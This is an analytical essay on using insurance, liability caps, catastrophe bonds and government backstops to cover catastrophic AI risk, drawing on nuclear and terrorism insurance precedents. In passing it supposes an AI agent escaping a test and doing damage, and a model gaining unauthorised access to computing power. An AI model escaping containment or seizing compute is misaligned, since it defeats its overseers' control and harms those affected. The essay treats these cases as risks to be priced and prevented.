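In 2025 Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay $20 billion themselves, but that such a bill might bankrupt the start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because they might be able to raise the money from investors. Anthropic has since grown, taking in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Its net loss for the half-year was $80.7 billion, though that includes changes in the value of its financial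 instruments. Media reports put its possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

A company worth that much can probably raise $20 billion in an ordinary month. Raising it after a disaster would be harder, because investors would doubt the company's future just when it had to pay.

Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay isn't the main reason to expect leading developers to take too little care. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave very differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share and the lack of reward for safety research that rivals can copy. If he is right, more money to cover losses wouldn't be enough, and insurance would have to change what developers do day to day.

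### Why premiums stop carrying information

As the earlier example of a $50 million limit showed, an insurer saves little by preventing harm above its limit. This can also steer a developer away from the better safeguard. Suppose a developer with a $2 billion policy is choosing between two safeguards, each costing $10 million a year. Better containment during testing would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 4 percent to 3 percent. Stronger protection against theft of the model would cut the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

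| Safeguard | Average harm prevented each year | Average saving to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Better containment | $20 million | $20 million |
| Protection against theft | $200 million | $2 million |

Even an insurer with perfect information would take only $2 million off the premium for the theft protection, so the discount wouldn't pay for the more valuable safeguard. Raising the coverage limit helps only if the insurer has the money to pay claims up to it. An insurer with $10 billion that promised $200 billion would still lose only its $10 billion, so it would be judgment-proof too.

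Weil concedes that extreme, improbable catastrophes are unlikely to affect premiums. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that premiums don't reflect.

He also argues that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary claims and disasters. He gives tighter containment, protection against theft and closer monitoring of agents as examples, and thinks the Hugging Face breach shows the overlap. The argument is convincing for containment, but less so for a safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen, because that would prevent very few ordinary claims.

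### How nuclear power handled the problem

American utilities were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s without affordable insurance, and insurers had no accident records to work from. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor owners to buy insurance, capped their liability and committed public money to losses above what private insurance covered. Insurers pooled their capital in what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI).

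Congress later replaced most of the public money with payments from the industry. The owner of each large nuclear site now has to carry $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors share the excess. Under the figures set in 2023, they can owe up to about $166 million per reactor, including a 5 percent surcharge, and no more than about $25 million per reactor a year. With roughly 95 reactors, the insurance and the shared payments come to about $16 billion. Liability is capped there, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any further losses.

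If a nuclear accident caused $10 billion of harm, insurers would pay $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors would pay the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor spread over at least four years. A company that owned only the damaged reactor would pay $100 million, the same as a blameless company that owned one reactor elsewhere. The payment therefore does little to punish carelessness, though the owner of the damaged reactor would also lose its plant.

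The payments give owners a reason to care about one another's plants. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island gave them a stronger reason, since another accident might have ended public tolerance of the industry. Insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the accident, so the other owners paid nothing. Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include engineers from other companies to inspect each plant and grade it in private.

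Those grades affect what owners pay to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a *mutual*, meaning an insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL covers the owners' own property and lost output, while ANI, which belongs to ordinary insurance companies, covers harm to the public. NEIL therefore shows that owners will police one another to protect their own plants, which is easier than getting them to protect the public.

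ANI seems to distinguish between plants. Its nuclear engineers inspect the sites, and it adds surcharges based on what they find. Trout reports that its ratings agree fairly well with the federal regulator's findings and with INPO's private safety index. He also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. Later accident records fitted the insurers' figure better.

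This is the best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster, but it has limits. Premiums include a margin for uncertainty, so a high premium can reflect an insurer's uncertainty rather than an expectation of frequent accidents. The study came out two years after Three Mile Island, when optimism about reactors was harder to defend. Insurers were also pricing only their own small layer of coverage, not the losses above it.

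Peer inspection didn't work by itself either. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The company running the plant replaced its leaders only after federal regulators found operators sleeping on duty and shut the plant in 1987.

### Did the liability cap make reactors less safe?

Critics of Price-Anderson say that its liability cap is a subsidy, and that it removes an owner's reason to prevent harm beyond the cap. The subsidy may be small. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 per reactor per year, though any such estimate depends on the assumed probability of a very large accident.

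A liability cap's effect on care is hard to measure. Trout argues that a high enough cap does little damage, because companies' safety efforts probably stop responding to further liability at some point. An owner facing a $16 billion bill may well take the same precautions as one facing $50 billion. Japan, which doesn't cap nuclear operators' liability, offers a rough comparison. Unlimited liability didn't prevent the Fukushima accident in 2011, and the government had to finance much of the compensation. One accident isn't conclusive, but it suggests that unlimited liability adds little incentive for care once a loss is far beyond what the company could pay.

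The original federal cover also did little to encourage care. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that the government based each plant's fee on its maximum power output. An owner could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor, but not by running it more carefully.

### Compulsory cover from a specialised insurer

Trout wants Congress to require AI insurance, but he thinks a careless version would achieve little. If the law made thousands of developers and deployers buy $100 million policies, insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and learn about the remaining risks only as claims came in. The largest companies would satisfy the law through captives, which are insurers they own themselves.

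His preferred law would apply only to a few frontier developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons, and insurers couldn't exclude these events. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength and couldn't be a captive, meaning one owned by the developer it insures.

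Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such policies. Trout would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make insurance companies form a joint pool if the developers didn't. He prefers the mutual because developers would own it and get back any surplus, so they would gain from research that made all of them safer. They could also lend it their engineers.

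At 6 to 10 percent of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Even $200 million is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the pace of early 2026. The larger limit would also give the insurer a reason to investigate. The $5 million of independent testing that saved the earlier insurer only $1 million a year would save this one $40 million, so it would be willing to pay for the testing.

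The mutual is the weaker part of the plan. If it had five members, their first year's premiums would total $600 million to $1 billion, less than a single $2 billion claim, so they would have to put in capital or find reinsurance. They are also fierce competitors who may not want a rival's engineers to study their systems. A mutual with five members isn't very different from the captives that Trout would ban, and the members might all prefer light scrutiny. NEIL has many more members, and they don't compete to release new reactors.

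Trout sees another danger in having only one insurer. Courts often judge negligence by what is normal in an industry, so an insurer that covered every developer could reduce its claims by keeping the industry's standards low. He therefore thinks compulsory cover works best alongside strict liability.

Weil also wants compulsory cover, but would have developers bear more of the loss. According to Trout, Weil would prefer insurance to pay only after the company had exhausted its own assets. This would remove nearly all the moral hazard, but the insurer would have no stake in smaller accidents, which are the ones it could learn from. If a developer couldn't afford the premium for a project, Weil would count that as a success, because the project was probably too dangerous.

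### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

To cover larger losses, Weil suggests *shared residual liability*, modelled on payments by nuclear reactor owners. Every frontier developer would owe part of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them caused and couldn't fully pay for.

Suppose a model causes $100 billion of harm, the developer responsible can pay only $40 billion, and four rivals have agreed to split the rest. Each rival would owe $15 billion. If each put the chance of this happening at 1 percent a year, it would expect to lose an average of $150 million a year through another company's carelessness, which is a good reason to demand inspections. Reactor owners built an inspection system even though they have at most about $166 million per reactor at stake in one another's accidents.

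However, developers could act on this stake only if they had the right to examine one another's systems, which contain trade secrets. Without that right, the arrangement would make careful companies pay for the failures of careless ones. It would also leave out foreign developers beyond the reach of American courts. And the payments would come due just after a disaster had frightened investors away from every AI company. Price-Anderson eases that problem by spreading the payments over several years, but victims then wait longer for their money.

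### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil also proposes that when a developer nearly causes a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages to reflect the harm that might have happened. This avoids the problem of collecting money after a catastrophe.

For example, an AI agent might escape from a test and do $20 million of damage before anyone stops it. If a court decided that one in twenty such escapes would have caused $10 billion of harm, more than the company could have paid, it could add 5 percent of that $10 billion, or $500 million, in punitive damages. The company would still be able to pay, and it would have a reason to fix its containment. Many American states don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so the developer would usually have to pay them itself.

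Trout (2024) made several objections. A jury would have to estimate how often near misses become disasters, and if it chose one in 200 instead of one in 20, the award would fall to $50 million. Developers might decide that spending on good lawyers is a safer investment than spending on good safeguards. The awards might also be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and here they would be 25 times the compensation.

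A developer would also gain by hiding near misses, because it pays nothing for incidents that nobody hears about. The idea would need to include a duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment that are large compared with the award. Fuel-tank owners in Michigan faced that arrangement, which probably limited hiding, but an outsider can find leaked fuel in the ground long afterwards.

### Catastrophe bonds

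*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes raising money that insurers don't have by selling catastrophe bonds to investors, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes. A separate company holds the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer pays them a high yearly return, called a *coupon*. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it.

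Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. Because the risk is new, investors would want a coupon that covers this loss plus four to six times as much again, or 10 to 14 percent in total. At 12 percent, the developer would pay $48 million a year on a $400 million bond.

How much the bond pays depends on its *trigger*, the event that releases the money. If the bond covers the part of a court award between $1 billion and $1.4 billion, an award of $900 million releases nothing. An award of $1.2 billion releases $200 million, and investors keep the other $200 million. An award of $10 billion releases all $400 million, and the developer owes the remaining $9.6 billion.

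Court awards measure the harm fairly well but can take years. A payout triggered by a measurable event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of computing power, would come quickly. But it might be $400 million for an escape that did $10 million of damage, and nothing for a $10 billion disaster that took some other form. Reti and Weil also consider a trigger based on AI losses across the industry, which avoids arguments over whose model caused the harm but makes each company less responsible for its own. They suggest combining methods, so that the event moves the money into escrow and a court later confirms who is liable.

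The high price investors charge for risk could strengthen the developer's incentive to improve safety. If a developer halved its yearly chance of a payout from 4 to 2 percent, a coupon set by the same rule, with a multiple of five, would fall from 24 to 12 percent. On $400 million, that would save the developer $48 million a year, although the investors' average loss would fall by only $8 million. The coupon would be set by a safety index produced by independent assessors, so the developer would get this saving only if the index reflected the improvement.

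Reti and Weil compare this index to credit ratings. The comparison is awkward because Weil later warned that companies had shopped for lenient credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. Unless investors chose and paid the assessors, companies could shop for lenient assessments in the same way.

The amounts are also small. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would hold $350 million to $500 million. The article's optimistic forecast is $3 billion to $5 billion within some years. An AI disaster would probably also bring down technology shares, so investors would want a higher return for the risk of losing on both at once. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against those shares. They add that weak demand for the bonds would be a sign that the danger is greater than developers admit, but investors might stay away only because they couldn't estimate the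 danger.

A bond like the ones Texas drillers had would keep the loss with the developer, because a solvent driller had to repay whatever the insurer spent. If a developer had to deposit $400 million of its own money and lost it after a serious safety failure, investors wouldn't need to price anything. But that is a tiny amount for a company worth more than $1 trillion, and an official would have to decide what counted as a failure.

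### The government as insurer

The US government's cover for terrorism is the nearest model, apart from nuclear power, for the federal backstop that some industry officials want. Before the attacks of September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies without charging for it. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and afterwards they excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

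Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers must offer terrorism cover, and each pays its own losses up to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government pays 80 percent of the rest. Total payouts can't exceed $100 billion a year, though Weil says Congress could set a different cap for AI. The government charges nothing in advance, but it can recover some of the money later through surcharges on policyholders.

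Free government cover would weaken a rich developer's incentives. A developer with $40 billion to lose and a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would save an average of $200 million a year from a safeguard that halves the chance. If the government paid for all losses above a $2 billion policy, the safeguard would save the insurer only $10 million a year, which is the most the developer could expect as a discount on its premium.

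Trout proposes that the government charge developers for covering these losses. He argues that it is already the insurer of last resort, because nobody believes it would refuse to help after a major disaster. In this example, the government would expect to lose $980 million a year, and the safeguard would cut that by $490 million. If the fee fell by the same amount, the developer would have a much stronger incentive to adopt the safeguard than under liability alone, because the fee would be based partly on harm the developer could never pay for. Taxpayers would still bear the cost of the disaster itself.

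To set the fee, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30 percent of respondents say that a disaster is likelier than 1 in 100, while the group predicted that only 15 percent would. Their score is the logarithm of 30 divided by 15, which is positive. The other 70 percent score below zero because the group predicted 85 percent. When people expect most others to answer honestly, they earn the most by doing the same. Developers would benefit from low estimates, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answers when setting its fee.

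The method can get experts to give honest estimates, but nobody can check those estimates against actual disasters, so a mistake the experts share would make the fee wrong too. Trout also recommends basing the fee on the computing power used to train each model. If the fee depended on little else, developers could lower it by training smaller models but not by making a given model safer, which is much the same flaw the old nuclear fee had.

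Part of his plan would reward safety more directly. The fees would help pay for research through *quadratic financing*, which gives more public money to projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the fees. If one developer gave $4 million alone, the fees would add nothing. This favours research that several rivals would use, which no single company wants to pay for.

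The table shows how several of these arrangements would divide a $10 billion loss, assuming everyone could pay their share and the policies covered the event.

| Arrangement | Insurers or investors | Company responsible | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cover as reported in 2025 | $0.3 billion | $9.7 billion | $0 |
| Catastrophe bond of $400 million | $0.4 billion | $9.6 billion | $0 |
| Trout's compulsory cover, $2 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | $0 |
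| The same cover with shared liability, if the company has only $4 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion from rivals |
| Price-Anderson, owner of one reactor | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion | $9.4 billion from other owners |
| Terrorism-style backstop, insurer pays the first $2 billion | $3.6 billion | $0 | $6.4 billion from taxpayers |

### Can anyone price a disaster that has never happened?

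Trout separates risks that insurers know about but can't measure from those that nobody has thought of. Life insurers had planned for pandemics and coped fairly well with COVID-19. Business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. AI catastrophes are a familiar idea by now, so insurers wouldn't be entirely unprepared, but they could still fail to foresee how one happens. Trout would require them to search regularly for new threats.

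Weil replies that an insurer doesn't need the exact probability, only a price at which it is willing to sell cover. That is enough to make cover available, but to make developers more careful, the price also has to change when they do. Suppose an insurer believes that the yearly chance of a payout is between 0.1 and 5 percent and, to be safe, charges every developer 8 percent of the limit. On a $2 billion limit, each pays $160 million whether or not it does extra testing. The premium discourages some risky activity, but like any flat premium, it creates moral hazard. Insurers could avoid this by making particular safeguards a condition of cover, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication, but they would first have to know which safeguards matter.

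### Does insurance crowd out regulation?

If Congress believed that insurers had AI under control, it might never build an agency that understood the technology. Trout accepts that this is a serious worry. He answers that private rules often work better under the threat of government action, and that insurers sometimes develop safety measures, such as the airbag, that the government later makes compulsory.

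The example of nuclear power only partly supports his argument. The industry's private inspectors and insurers work alongside a federal regulator that can close a plant, and the Peach Bottom plant changed its management after the regulator had closed it. An insurer's strongest threat is to withdraw cover, but that stops a company only if the law requires companies to be insured in order to operate. Even then, officials must be willing to enforce the law against a developer whose customers include much of the economy.

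### Harm that money can't repair

Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Losses on that scale from an AI disaster would exceed the value of any company and the capital of every insurer. The courts might not be working well enough afterwards to award damages, and if AI killed most people, there would be few left to compensate. Lawyers writing for Bloomberg Law say that insurance considerations "may largely become irrelevant" if AI causes harm on a civilisational scale.

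Financial pressure can still work before such a disaster, through Trout's yearly fee or Weil's damages for near misses. Both act like a tax on risk, and both depend on somebody estimating a risk that can't be checked against past records. If the estimate is ten times too low, the developer pays a tenth of what it should and continues the risky work. A rule that forbids training or releasing a model until it has passed certain tests doesn't depend on that estimate in the same way, though regulators still have to choose the tests. The power to suspend a dangerous model, which the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary, would also work on a company that isn't afraid of having to pay.
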